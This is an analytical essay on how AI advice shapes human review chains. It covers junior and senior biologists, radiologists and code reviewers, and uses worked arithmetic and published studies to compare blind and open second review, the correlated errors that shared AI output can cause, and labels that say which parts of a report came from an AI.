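The 50% error rate is also artificial. The classifier was right about 1,609 of the 1,864 photographs from which Morrison and colleagues chose, or 86%. They included extra errors so that all four combinations would come up equally often, which is a sensible way to study rare cases but makes complementary performance much easier to reach. Let r be the experts' final accuracy where the AI was right, and w their final accuracy where it was wrong. In the sentence group, the average of r and w was 0.569. To beat the AI at its ordinary accuracy, these experts would need

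0.863r + 0.137w > 0.863

which is possible only if r is above 0.97. They would have to end up right about almost every bird that the AI got right. People might of course follow a better tool more readily, but then they would probably resist fewer of its errors too.

Calling these participants "experts" is also generous, as they identified fewer than half the birds on their own. This was partly because they had no information about location or habitat, which birders normally use. A senior biologist with the full camera-trap record might be harder to mislead. She might also skip the explanation, which everyone in the experiment had to open.

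### From one reviewer to the next

Each of the 136 people worked alone, so what follows about teams is inference.

Suppose the AI wrongly identifies a bird as an American goldfinch and cites its yellow body and black and white wings. The junior biologist isn't sure, but she finds the explanation reasonable and accepts the answer. In her notes she writes, "American goldfinch: small, yellow, black and white wings." The senior biologist now has a description that is true of goldfinches, from a colleague who has looked at the photograph. She will probably assume that the junior saw those features before naming the bird, but the junior may have looked for them only after reading the AI's explanation.

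Similarly, *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) argues that students can produce sophisticated explanations they have not internalised, because an AI supplies the wording, and that they may mistake this wording for their own understanding. The claim is untested in the paper, but it suggests that a junior could pass on an AI's reason in good faith. Asking her why she chose the goldfinch might not reveal the problem, since she would have a fluent answer.

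Rewriting the AI's reason may make it more persuasive. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested a simplified hiring decision in which the human knew about a candidate's personality fit and the AI did not. Seeing the AI's reasoning made people trust the AI more and use their own extra knowledge less. The paper leaves open whether experts would resist because they trust their own knowledge, or be more susceptible if the reasoning used authoritative-sounding jargon from their field. A junior who rewrites the AI's rough sentence in proper ornithological language would be adding that kind of jargon.

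The junior may also leave out evidence that the AI is wrong. If the AI names the wrong bird and shows three photographs that don't match its answer, an expert who sees them has a reason to hesitate. But the junior will probably record only the species and perhaps a feature or two, so the senior has less reason to doubt the answer than the junior had.

A senior who sees only the junior's summaries could give up more of her right answers. Take 100 cases in which the AI is wrong and the senior would be right on her own, and suppose that the photographs fit the wrong answer in half of them. If she sees the photographs and behaves like the experts in the experiment, she keeps her right answer in about 43 cases. If she sees only the junior's neat summaries, and they affect her as fitting photographs affected the experts, she keeps it in 29. The assumption about summaries could well be wrong, since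 sentences had no clear effect on the experts, but a department would want to test it before deciding that seniors can manage without the AI's original explanation.

There are also reasons to expect less trouble. A junior who has to write down her reasons may notice that one of them is false. A senior who knows the junior may give her reasons little weight, particularly if the junior has never seen a goldfinch. The bird experiment provides no evidence on either point.

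### What the junior learns

A wrong explanation can still do harm after people stop working with the AI. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 160 people on the effects of pairing correct advice with wrong explanations. The explanations reduced the performance of the human-AI team during the collaboration. People also picked up flawed reasoning from them and did the task less well after they stopped working with the AI. The paper calls this lasting harm a misinformation effect and describes it as damage to procedural knowledge, or knowing what steps to take. In birdwatching, this would include knowing which features to check and what each one rules out.

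A review might not catch this. In the cerulean warbler case, the AI names the bird correctly but cites a grey head, which the species doesn't have. The junior accepts the answer, and the senior sees that it is right and approves it. The record is accurate, but the junior may now believe that cerulean warblers have grey heads, and she may take the senior's approval as confirmation.

Even when the senior does step in, correcting the answer may not correct the junior's belief. Suppose the AI has wrongly named a yellow-billed cuckoo and described the species as white with a black wing. The senior changes the species name. The junior learns that this bird wasn't a cuckoo, but not that the description of cuckoos was wrong. With the goldfinch, her belief about the species was already true. She needs to know which feature of the bird in front of her ruled out a goldfinch, and she can't learn that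 from a changed species name.

The correction also has to reach the junior. In the Poitiers emergency unit, seniors validated the night residents' reports the next morning, when the residents might have gone home. Unless someone sends the changed report back, the resident learns nothing from the correction. It is an open question whether juniors usually see such corrections, and whether seeing them undoes what a bad explanation has taught. The bird experiment couldn't settle the second question because participants received no feedback between birds.

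Working with an AI can weaken later performance even without bad explanations. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports experiments on arithmetic and reading comprehension in which people used an AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost access to it. They performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports a four-week study in which people judged whether information was true. They were more accurate with the AI's help, but their accuracy on new items without it declined from week to week. A junior whose unaided work is getting worse may therefore have learned something false, or she may have had too little practice. Correcting her beliefs would help only with the first problem.

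How a junior uses the tool probably matters. In a study described in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), people who were told how they had been using an AI assistant became less likely to ask it for the answer and later did better without it. Rewarding people for using less help had no effect. A senior could give similar feedback, for example by telling a junior that she had changed her answer to match the AI's in nine of their last ten disagreements. But there is little evidence on how to design the assistant itself. According to the same paper, only one adequately powered randomised trial, in a secondary school, has compared assistants that leave the reasoning to learners with assistants that do it for them, and then tested the learners without help.

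A department could run a small version of such a trial. Seniors would correct only the species name for half the juniors. For the other half, they would also mark any false statement in the AI's explanation, even when the species was right. Some weeks later, all the juniors would identify new photographs without the AI, including photographs of species the AI had described wrongly. The department would also need to record how long the seniors spent marking explanations, because correct answers would take longer to review than if they checked only the species name.

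## Whether the second reviewer is an independent check

Once a junior has accepted a wrong answer from the AI, the team depends on the senior to catch it. The argument that she usually will runs as follows:

1. The junior makes some mistakes.
2. The senior makes mistakes too, but mostly on different cases.
3. The senior has time to look at each case properly.
4. So few mistakes get past both of them.

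We can safely assume that juniors make mistakes, but whether the senior makes mistakes on different cases and has time to review the work depends on the workplace. AI can make both less likely. If both people see the same AI output, it can lead them to the same mistake. If the AI also helps juniors finish more work, the senior has less time to review each piece.

### The arithmetic of a second look

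The share of cases that end in an uncaught error is

surviving errors = P(first wrong) × P(second misses it, given that the first is wrong)

The senior's overall error rate can be used for the last term only if her errors are independent of the junior's, meaning that she is no more likely to be wrong on a case the junior got wrong than on any other. If that were true and she was wrong on 20% of all cases, she would miss 20% of the junior's errors, and review would reduce a junior error rate of 8% to 1.6%. Independence is doubtful because some cases, such as those with a blurred photograph, are hard for both of them. It is even more doubtful when both of them see the same wrong AI answer.

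A shared AI answer can also hide a mistake. Two biologists who misidentify a bird separately will often pick different wrong species, and their disagreement alerts the team. If both accept the AI's wrong species, they agree, and the team has no disagreement to prompt another check.

In an invented example, a junior handles 1,000 cases with the AI's help and passes on 80 errors, 60 of which she adopted from the AI and 20 of which were her own. In blind review, the senior judges each case before seeing the junior's answer or the AI's, and catches 80% of the errors. In open review, the senior sees the AI output from the start and still catches 80% of the junior's own errors, but only 40% of those that came from the AI.

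| Type of review | Junior's own errors caught | Adopted errors caught | Errors that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 16 of 20 | 48 of 60 | 16 |
| Open | 16 of 20 | 24 of 60 | 40 |

The senior is equally skilled in both rows, but two and a half times as many errors go uncaught in open review. The 40% is based on the assumption that the AI leads her to give up half the right answers she would have reached alone. This is plausible, because in the bird experiment, experts who saw photographs gave up more than half of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

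Blind review also deprives the senior of the AI's help. In the example, open review catches 40 of the 80 errors, so blind review is better only if the unaided senior catches more than half. If she caught 45% on her own, 44 errors would remain, and the department would do better to show her the AI output. But the AI's answer can't directly correct the 60 errors that came from it. It can help with the junior's own 20, but even if the senior caught all of those in open review, 36 of the AI's 60 would remain. To reduce errors further, open review would have to help her catch the AI's errors, for example if a mismatched explanation made her suspicious.

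The example also leaves out the right answers that a reviewer overturns. The junior got 920 cases right. If the blind senior is wrong on 5% of these and her answer automatically replaces the junior's, she adds 46 errors to the 16 she missed, making 62. If open review overturns only 1% of right answers, it adds about nine errors to its 40, making about 49, which is fewer than blind review. With the catch rates in the table, blind review leaves fewer errors only if the percentage of right answers it overturns is at most 2.6 points higher than open review's.

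Sending disagreements to arbitration, as breast screening programmes do, avoids much of this drawback. With yes-or-no answers, the blind senior would disagree with the junior on 110 of the 1,000 cases, 64 where the junior was wrong and 46 where the senior was wrong. Someone would then have to settle these cases, alone or in a group discussion.

### When reviewers see the same AI output

Experiments so far suggest that a shared AI output changes people's answers less than the example implies. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read 40 X-rays of dogs and decide whether each of 33 findings was present. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise.

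When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its answers immediately marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. The first group also agreed more with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 compared with 0.49 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). None of the radiologists saw a colleague's answers, so the AI probably made their answers more alike.

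More agreement would be welcome if it came only from better answers. Fogliato and colleagues checked this on the findings where they expected radiologists to disagree least, because the reference answers were most reliable there. When the AI was right, 96% of answers were correct in the group that saw its advice at once and 94% in the group that answered first. When it was wrong, 62% and 66% were correct. Seeing the advice at once therefore seems to have made people more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

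A four-point loss is much smaller than the halving in the worked example. The groups were also small, and the difference on flagged findings was just short of significant at the usual 5% level. On findings that needed urgent care, the effect almost disappeared (67% against 65%). But these radiologists saw only the AI's answer. A senior in a real review may also see that a colleague has accepted it, which could make it more persuasive.

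Answering first can also lead reviewers to underuse the AI's advice. The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, or about 5% of those that had differed from it. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they left a lot of good advice unused. They also found the AI useful for only 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group. Similarly, the doctors who diagnosed heart traces before seeing the AI's advice did much worse than those who saw the trace and the advice together.

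This stubbornness is a drawback in a junior who needs the AI's help, but it may be useful in a senior whose job is to provide a separate opinion. A department could therefore show the junior the AI's advice from the start and have the senior record an answer before seeing any other opinion. This arrangement needn't be slower, since both groups of radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image. Fogliato and colleagues had no second reviewers, so the combination is untested. Researchers in a screening experiment also tried telling the second reviewer which opinion came from the AI.

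The AI can also affect which cases reach a second reviewer. Fogliato and colleagues asked the radiologists whether they would want a colleague's opinion on each finding. When the radiologist saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had the AI's answers from the start wanted a second opinion 11% of the time, and those who answered first wanted one 6% of the time. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, the figures were 1% and 3%. Agreement with the AI seems to have reassured the radiologists. In a department where seniors see only the cases that juniors refer, the errors a junior has adopted from the AI would be among the least likely to reach them.

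Reviewers may converge even more if they read the AI's assessment instead of the original work. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, tried this with a research paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. The four original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8 on a scale where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above. ChatGPT-5.1 then wrote a detailed critique without a rating, and four other researchers rated the paper from that critique. They could also open the paper, but only two did. Their ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6.

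Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared critique may have anchored the four researchers towards the borderline. If so, a conference chair who treated their ratings as four independent opinions would be overconfident. But this is one paper with four new raters, and different people might have agreed even without the critique. There is also no correct rating to compare theirs with, so the narrower range could mean that the critique misled everyone in the same way or that it prevented an eccentric score.

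Wang and colleagues also had the AI rate the paper from its own critique and check that critique for faults. It gave the paper an 8 and found no faults in the critique. A single trial proves little, but an AI reviewing its own work is an obvious example of a second reviewer that may repeat the first one's mistakes.

### Whether blinding is enough

A blind reviewer can't copy the AI's mistakes, but she may still make the same ones. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison to date, studies a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If not, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides between them.

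Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure by recombining more than 41,000 judgements from 10 existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which one person receives the AI's advice and makes the final decision. The tree was more accurate in all 10 datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average.

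The two arrangements differ in what happens when the first person and the AI disagree. The table gives the share of these disagreements that ended in the right answer.

| Who was right | Share of all cases | One person with AI advice | Second person decides unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The first person | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answers, whether or not they should have. The unaided second person was much more likely to side with the AI, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. On these rounded figures, the tree gained 7.8 points where the AI was right and lost 4.3 where it was wrong.

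The 47% is discouraging for a team that wants the second person to catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, participants agreed with it more often than not, even though they had never seen its answer. Presumably the cases that misled the AI were also hard for people. Many participants were laypeople, and a senior specialist should do better, but the 80% catch rate in the worked example now seems optimistic.

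The second person also doesn't see every AI error. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases, and the first person disagreed with it in 13%, so in roughly a tenth of all cases the two agreed on the wrong answer. The tree accepts those answers without further review. A senior who reviewed every case might catch some of them.

The comparison also gives the tree an advantage, because the tree brings in a second person for about a third of cases, while the usual arrangement has only one person. Some of the gain may come from the extra human judgement rather than from keeping the judgements separate. A fairer test for a workplace would compare the tree with a team in which a junior works with AI advice and a senior then reviews the junior's work, but none of the 10 datasets includes such a team.

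These data also give some support to the objection about losing the AI's help. In four of the datasets, some participants received explanations with or instead of the AI's advice, under 16 conditions. The tree was more accurate in 11 of these comparisons and less accurate in three. All three involved telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task in which unaided people were right only 51.1% of the time. The deciding vote is then little better than chance, and people do better if they see the AI's output.

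It therefore matters who casts the deciding vote. Berger and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their unaided accuracy. When someone from the weakest group judged first and someone from the strongest decided disagreements, the tree was 17 points more accurate than giving the first person AI advice. With a weak second person, it was one point less accurate. They suggest giving the deciding vote to senior staff, who would be needed only for disagreements. The 17-point gain may be an overestimate, because the simulation seems to use the same answers that were used to sort people. Some of the "strong" second people may have just been lucky on those cases.

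### Replacing one reader with an AI

If an AI can judge cases separately from people, a hospital might use it to replace one of its two human readers. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye. Three retina specialists had labelled every photograph without seeing the AI's answers. Baek and colleagues used these labels to compare ordinary double reading with a procedure like the hybrid confirmation tree, in which the AI replaces one of the first two readers.

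| Disease | Cases found by people only | Cases found with the AI as one reader | AI misses that the specialists corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 84.5% | 84.2–95.0% | 2–20 of 67 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% | 95.9–96.8% | 17–20 of 37 |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 98.2% | 98.5–99.4% | 0–1 of 2 |

The ranges cover the three possible pairs of specialists. Using the AI made no significant difference to the share of diabetic retinopathy and vein occlusion cases found. It cut the number of human readings per photograph from just over two to between 1.02 and 1.11.

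The AI's misses are a good test of independence. The final answer is in effect a majority vote, so a case the AI missed is corrected only if both specialists find it. In diabetic retinopathy, each specialist labelled between 7.0% and 7.6% of photographs as diseased, and the true figure was 7.8%, so each probably found about nine in ten cases. If their errors were independent of the AI's, both specialists in a pair should have found about 80% of the cases it missed, but they both found only 46% to 54%. The specialists never saw the AI's answers, so these shared misses must come from the photographs themselves.

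For macular degeneration, the result depended on which specialists worked with the AI. One labelled 17.4% of photographs as diseased, another 12.5% and the third 7.8%. The two pairs that included the first specialist found more cases than the all-human procedure but also raised more false alarms. The other pair often overruled the AI when it had found a real case, and did no better than the all-human procedure. A senior reviewer who is reluctant to flag disease may likewise cancel out the benefit of a sensitive AI, even if she never sees its output.

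Replacing one of two specialists with the AI would nearly halve the department's total number of readings, but it could increase the work of whoever settles disagreements. For vein occlusion, two specialists disagreed on only 0.2% to 0.3% of photographs, while the AI and a specialist disagreed on 7.3%. Among 1,000 photographs, the number that needed a deciding vote would rise from two or three to 73. If the department's one senior specialist casts those votes, her part of the work would grow more than twentyfold.

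Baek and colleagues reconstructed all of this from stored labels. Two of the four authors work for the company that makes the AI. The correct answers came partly from the same three specialists, which may have favoured the all-human procedure. In a live service, the deciding specialist might see the earlier answers, which would bring back the anchoring problem. Baek and colleagues recommend that each reader record an answer before seeing anyone else's.

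*AI-assisted radiologists vs. standard double reading for rib fracture detection* (Sun, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a more striking result. In 2019 and 2020, two residents and five radiologists with more experience reported on chest scans at a hospital in Beijing, and senior radiologists checked their reports. Together, they identified 69.2% of the 188 patients with broken ribs. In 2024, the same seven reread the scans with an AI but without a senior's check, and identified 94.2%.

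This comparison doesn't show that an AI is more useful than a senior colleague, because the first readers had gained several years of experience in between, and nobody measured how they would have done in 2024 on their own. The count also included 375 old fractures without signs of healing activity, only a third of which were mentioned in the original reports. A radiologist in an emergency department may see an old fracture and not think it worth recording, but that can't explain all the omissions, because more than half of the fresh fractures in which the bone had barely moved were also missing from the original reports.

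The original result still shows that double reading without AI can miss fractures, since two people looked at each scan and both missed 58 patients who had them. Sun and colleagues don't separate the first reader's misses from the senior reader's, so we can't tell how many misses the senior reader's check prevented.

With the AI, the first readers missed 195 of 721 broken ribs, and the AI alone missed 209 of 719. These similar miss rates suggest that the readers mostly found what the AI marked and overlooked what it didn't. If a senior reader checked their reports using the same AI, many of the fractures the first readers had missed would also be unmarked on her screen. The hospital would most need her to look at the scan afresh to find those fractures.

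### Whether the senior has time

Taking a fresh look takes time, and the best evidence on how AI affects reviewers' time comes from software. Developers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure.

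The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but its pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Over the course of the study, review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
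| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a reviewer may read a change closely and find nothing wrong. Automated reviewers may also have raised some of the points that people used to raise. But nearly a third of pull requests now had no human review, so the senior didn't look at them at all.

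The usual signs of lower quality did not appear. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that they can't rule out slower or less visible damage.

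That is a fair reading, because merge rates are a very weak test of review. In the 1,000 invented cases, if the reviewer rejects every error she catches and approves everything else, she approves 936 cases under blind review and 960 under open review. The approval rates differ by only 2.4 percentage points, but 16 errors survive blind review and 40 survive open review. In software, the difference would be even harder to see in merge rates, because developers can correct a faulty change and then merge it.

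Undone changes are more informative, because they reflect what happened after the review. But a faulty change is undone only if someone notices the fault and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. A fault that makes the code harder to maintain may go unnoticed for years. To measure how well the reviewers worked, the company would need to know which submitted changes were faulty and how many of those the reviewers caught, which is the last term of the formula. He and colleagues had no such record.

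Other evidence suggests that reviewers have not simply stopped paying attention to AI-written code, and that they may examine it more closely when they do review it. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those written with AI drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of the five AI agents it covers received more comments on average than human ones, although those from all five were merged faster.

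The decline in human review may also be concentrated among certain people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that pull requests with traces of AI were less likely to receive a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors accounted for it. The company in He and colleagues' study adopted AI enthusiastically and set no limit on AI spending, so its reviewers may have faced more pressure than most.

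The features that make a review quick also tend to make it less independent. All four researchers who rated a paper from an AI's critique found this easier than ordinary reviewing, and two of them never opened the paper. A senior who reviews a case blind has to work through all of it herself, which may take as long as the junior's reading did.

In the worked example, blind review of all 1,000 cases catches 64 errors and open review catches 40. If the senior has time to read only some cases blind and picks them at random, she needs to read 625 to catch 40 errors. With less time than that, she would catch more by reviewing all 1,000 with the AI output in view. She could improve on a random choice by concentrating on cases where the junior and the AI agree, which include all 60 adopted errors but also most of the junior's right answers. Even a few dozen blind readings of those cases would let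 the department estimate how many errors its quicker reviews miss, which it can't do from merge rates.

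## Telling the second reviewer what came from the AI

A senior who has no time to read a case blind has to start from the junior's report, and it would help her to know how much of it came from the AI. This information is the report's provenance (for example, "The AI flagged a haemorrhage and the resident agreed"), which is different from an explanation of why its answer is right (for example, "There is a bright crescent along the inside of the skull").

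A reviewer can receive accurate information without being told that it came from an AI. In the goldfinch example, the senior biologist received a description that was true of goldfinches, but she had no way of knowing that the AI had supplied it.

### Whose judgement it is

A resident opens a head scan, sees the AI's flag, looks at the marked area, agrees, and writes "small haemorrhage, left frontal lobe". Whether that judgement is hers, the AI's or both depends on what she would have written without the flag. She might have found the haemorrhage on her own, recognised it only after the AI marked it, or had doubts and gone along with the AI. The report reads the same in all three cases, and she may not know which one is true.

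The senior needs to know because it determines how much the resident's agreement is worth. Suppose the AI is right on 85% of scans and the resident, working alone, on 80%. If they judge separately and their errors are independent, the chance that an answer they agree on is right is

(0.85 × 0.80) / (0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20) = 0.96

If the resident always accepts the AI's answer, they agree on every scan and are right on 85%. If she forms her own opinion but gives way in half of their disagreements, the figure is 89%. The real differences would be smaller, because people and AIs tend to find the same cases hard. Even so, the senior can't tell from the report which figure applies.

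It is therefore fair to call the judgement both the resident's and the AI's, as long as the senior counts it as one opinion rather than two. She could count it as two only if she knew what the resident thought before seeing the flag. She can't learn that from the label "AI-assisted", which applies in all three cases.

### The Strasbourg experiment

Even a crude label may be useful. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) tested one that told the second reader whether the first reader was a radiologist or an AI.

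The study used mammograms from 220 women in Strasbourg, 85 of whom had cancer. Five radiologists and a commercial AI each acted as first reader and marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists, acting as second readers, then reviewed all 220 women's mammograms with a first reader's marks on them. For each review, a computer randomly chose whether the marks came from the AI or a radiologist and, separately, whether to reveal the source. All the marks were plain boxes, so their appearance wouldn't reveal the source. The second reader could accept, dismiss or add marks, and her decision was final.

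Second readers corrected the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and 13.6% when they didn't. These figures seem to be shares of all reviews, including those with nothing to correct, rather than shares of the first readers' errors, because they match 84 and 60 out of 440 reviews. Another table, which counts each breast separately, shows that second readers corrected 213 of 446 errors, or 48%.

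Revealing the source also seems to have improved the final decisions. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that it multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.42. Since 82.9% of all final decisions were correct, that would mean roughly 80% were correct with the source hidden and 85% with it shown.

According to the abstract, readers made the extra corrections because they learned that the first reader was an AI. The results don't support a claim that specific, because the two percentages combine reviews of AI marks with reviews of radiologists' marks. Some of the benefit may have come from knowing that a mark was a colleague's.

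The abstract also presents the final results of reviews that began with the AI as the AI's own performance. The body of the paper gives the figures separately:

| | AI alone | AI, then second reader | Radiologist alone | Radiologist, then second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.0% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

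The AI raised many false alarms, partly because Sossavi and colleagues had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity. Second readers removed enough of these to raise accuracy by almost seven points, but the AI's first readings were so much worse that final accuracy was still lower when it read first. Yet among first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading (2.05 times in the abstract, 2.14 in the results).

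Sossavi and colleagues interpret the doubled odds as a sign that radiologists examined the AI's opinions more critically, but the AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot. Second readers corrected 63% of its false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, 46% of those about small ones and 21% of those about harmless masses. The comparison accounts for whether the first reader was wrong but not for how obvious the mistake was, so it can't separate closer scrutiny from easier errors. The test of disclosure doesn't have this problem, because the reviews that carried a label were chosen at random.

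On 13 occasions, second readers also dismissed a real cancer that the AI had flagged, but they never dismissed one that a radiologist had flagged. These dismissals account for the whole difference in final sensitivity between AI-first and radiologist-first readings. If half of the readings of cancers began with the AI, about 27 of those 184 AI-first readings ended in a miss. Without the 13 dismissals, the second readers would have found about 92% of the cancers, slightly more than when a radiologist read first. Most of the areas the AI marked were false alarms (304 of 420), so a reader who habitually dismissed its marks would usually have been right. Labelling the source doesn't seem to have caused the dismissals, since seven happened with the source shown and six with it hidden.

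The experiment is good evidence that disclosure can help, but it doesn't reliably show how much. The counts in the results table imply that first readers were right about 75% of the time overall, when an even mix of the AI and the radiologists should have been right about 79% of the time. One of the researchers works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI. Nearly four in ten of the women had cancer, which may have made everyone more alert than in ordinary screening. The second readers had three to 18 years' experience, and the study was too small to show whether experience changed how they treated the AI.

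They had also received a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes. A label may be much less useful to a reviewer who doesn't know what the AI tends to get wrong.

### Labels in wildlife recording

Wildlife platforms already label identifications this way. On iNaturalist, people post photographs of animals and plants and identify each other's finds, with software suggesting likely species. If someone selects a suggestion, a small icon appears beside the identification. Other users can't tell whether that person followed the suggestion or already knew the species and clicked on it to save typing, according to the platform's help page, *How can I tell if someone selected a computer vision suggestion?* (2023).

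The icon can also be missing when the name came from the AI, because someone who doesn't know what she has photographed can read the suggestion and type the name herself. In a discussion on the platform's forum, *Opinion on the computer vision icon?*, one user calls the icon "a mark of shame", and several admit to typing names out to avoid it. Others click on suggestions constantly and don't mind people knowing. One user who identifies other people's finds says the icon is very helpful, because she is more likely to explain a disagreement when it is absent. But it may be absent only because the person was embarrassed to be seen using the suggestion.

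The British recording system iRecord keeps a fuller log. Skinner and Hutchinson, in *Image recognition in iRecord*, explain that its app shows the three most likely species for a photograph and rates the AI's confidence in each as red, amber or green. Since March 2025, iRecord has logged the suggestions, whether the recorder chose the same species, and whether the expert who checked the record (the verifier) accepted, changed or rejected it. The developers plan to show verifiers the AI's result and whether it matched the recorder's choice.

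That would give verifiers more information than an icon does, but a match between the recorder's identification and the AI's could mislead them. If the recorder picked the species from the AI's list, her agreement with the AI adds little. The log that Skinner and Hutchinson describe doesn't include what she thought before she saw the list, so a verifier couldn't tell whether she had identified the species independently.

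The meaning of a match also depends on the species. Skinner and Hutchinson report that the AI's first suggestion was right for 83% of 6.2 million photographs overall, but for 92% of moths, 14% of mosses and 10% of liverworts. The label "Suggested by AI" is therefore reassuring on a moth record but close to a warning on a moss record. Even the high figures may be too high, because the test treated accepted records as correct, and some recorders may have chosen those names from the AI's suggestions. iRecord also supplies accepted records to train the AI. A verifier would still learn more from the label if the AI's accuracy for that group of species appeared next to it.

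### What colleagues did before

A label describes one case, but a reviewer might also want to know how her colleagues have handled similar advice. For example, two of them may have rejected such a flag because it marked a calcium deposit. *Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "social transparency" for information about who did what with the AI's advice, when, and why. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) notes that a team can add this information without changing the model, even if no one understands how the model works.

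Ehsan and colleagues explored the idea in interviews with 29 people who used, designed or built AI systems. Each imagined being a salesperson whose AI recommended a price of $100, then chose their own price. They then saw what three coworkers had done with the AI's advice. One coworker, a director, had sold below cost to keep a customer. Afterwards, 26 of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10.

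Ehsan and colleagues' exercise had no correct price, so it shows only that coworkers' decisions influenced people and made them more confident. It doesn't establish that the information made people more cautious, as Ehsan and colleagues suggest. One participant said the director's discount gave her permission to do the same. In a hospital, a resident might reject a good flag because a consultant had once rejected a similar one, and seeing the consultant's name would make this anchoring worse.

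Participants ranked "what" and "why" well above "who" and "when", so a team might leave out names without losing much. Salespeople mostly welcomed full visibility, but many participants from healthcare and government had concerns. Participants also worried about groupthink, having too much to read, and whether busy people would bother to write down their reasons. One designer said it was hard to persuade oncologists to give a system any feedback. The evidence on medicine is thin because only five participants worked in healthcare, and four of them were designers.

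### The cost of being seen to use AI

The main objection to labels is that people may hide their use of AI if colleagues will think less of them for it. The forum users who type out species names are an example of this.

There is good evidence that colleagues think less of people who use AI. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, ran four experiments with 4,439 people, which Dolan (2025) describes one by one in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one, participants read about employees who had help from an AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated those helped by an AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others. In another, participants imagined using either AI or an ordinary tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected this kind of judgement and said they would be less likely than the others to disclose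 what they had used.

Professionals judge each other in much the same way. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, 276 clinicians rated a fictional physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 when the physician used no AI, 4.99 when the physician used it to verify a decision and 3.79 when it was the main decision-making tool. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers assessed identical computer code and rated the engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

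These experiments measure opinions, mostly of people the raters had never met. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) shows that fear of such opinions can make people do their jobs worse. He hired 450 freelancers to sort 50 blurred images into categories. They gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI that was right 85% of the time, and could then switch to it. A human resources specialist would rate them, and 30% would be invited back at double the pay.

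Workers who knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases and got 79.1% of their final answers right. Workers who knew that the specialist would also see how often they had switched did so in 26.2% of cases and got 76.4% right. The second group took slightly longer over their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to switch.

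All the workers knew that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be if they did the same task again with the same AI. Telling some of them that the specialist had heard about their good track record made no difference. The workers' fears were realistic. When Almog rehired some of them and had them rate one another, with money at stake for picking accurate partners, three extra switches to the AI's answer hurt a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer.

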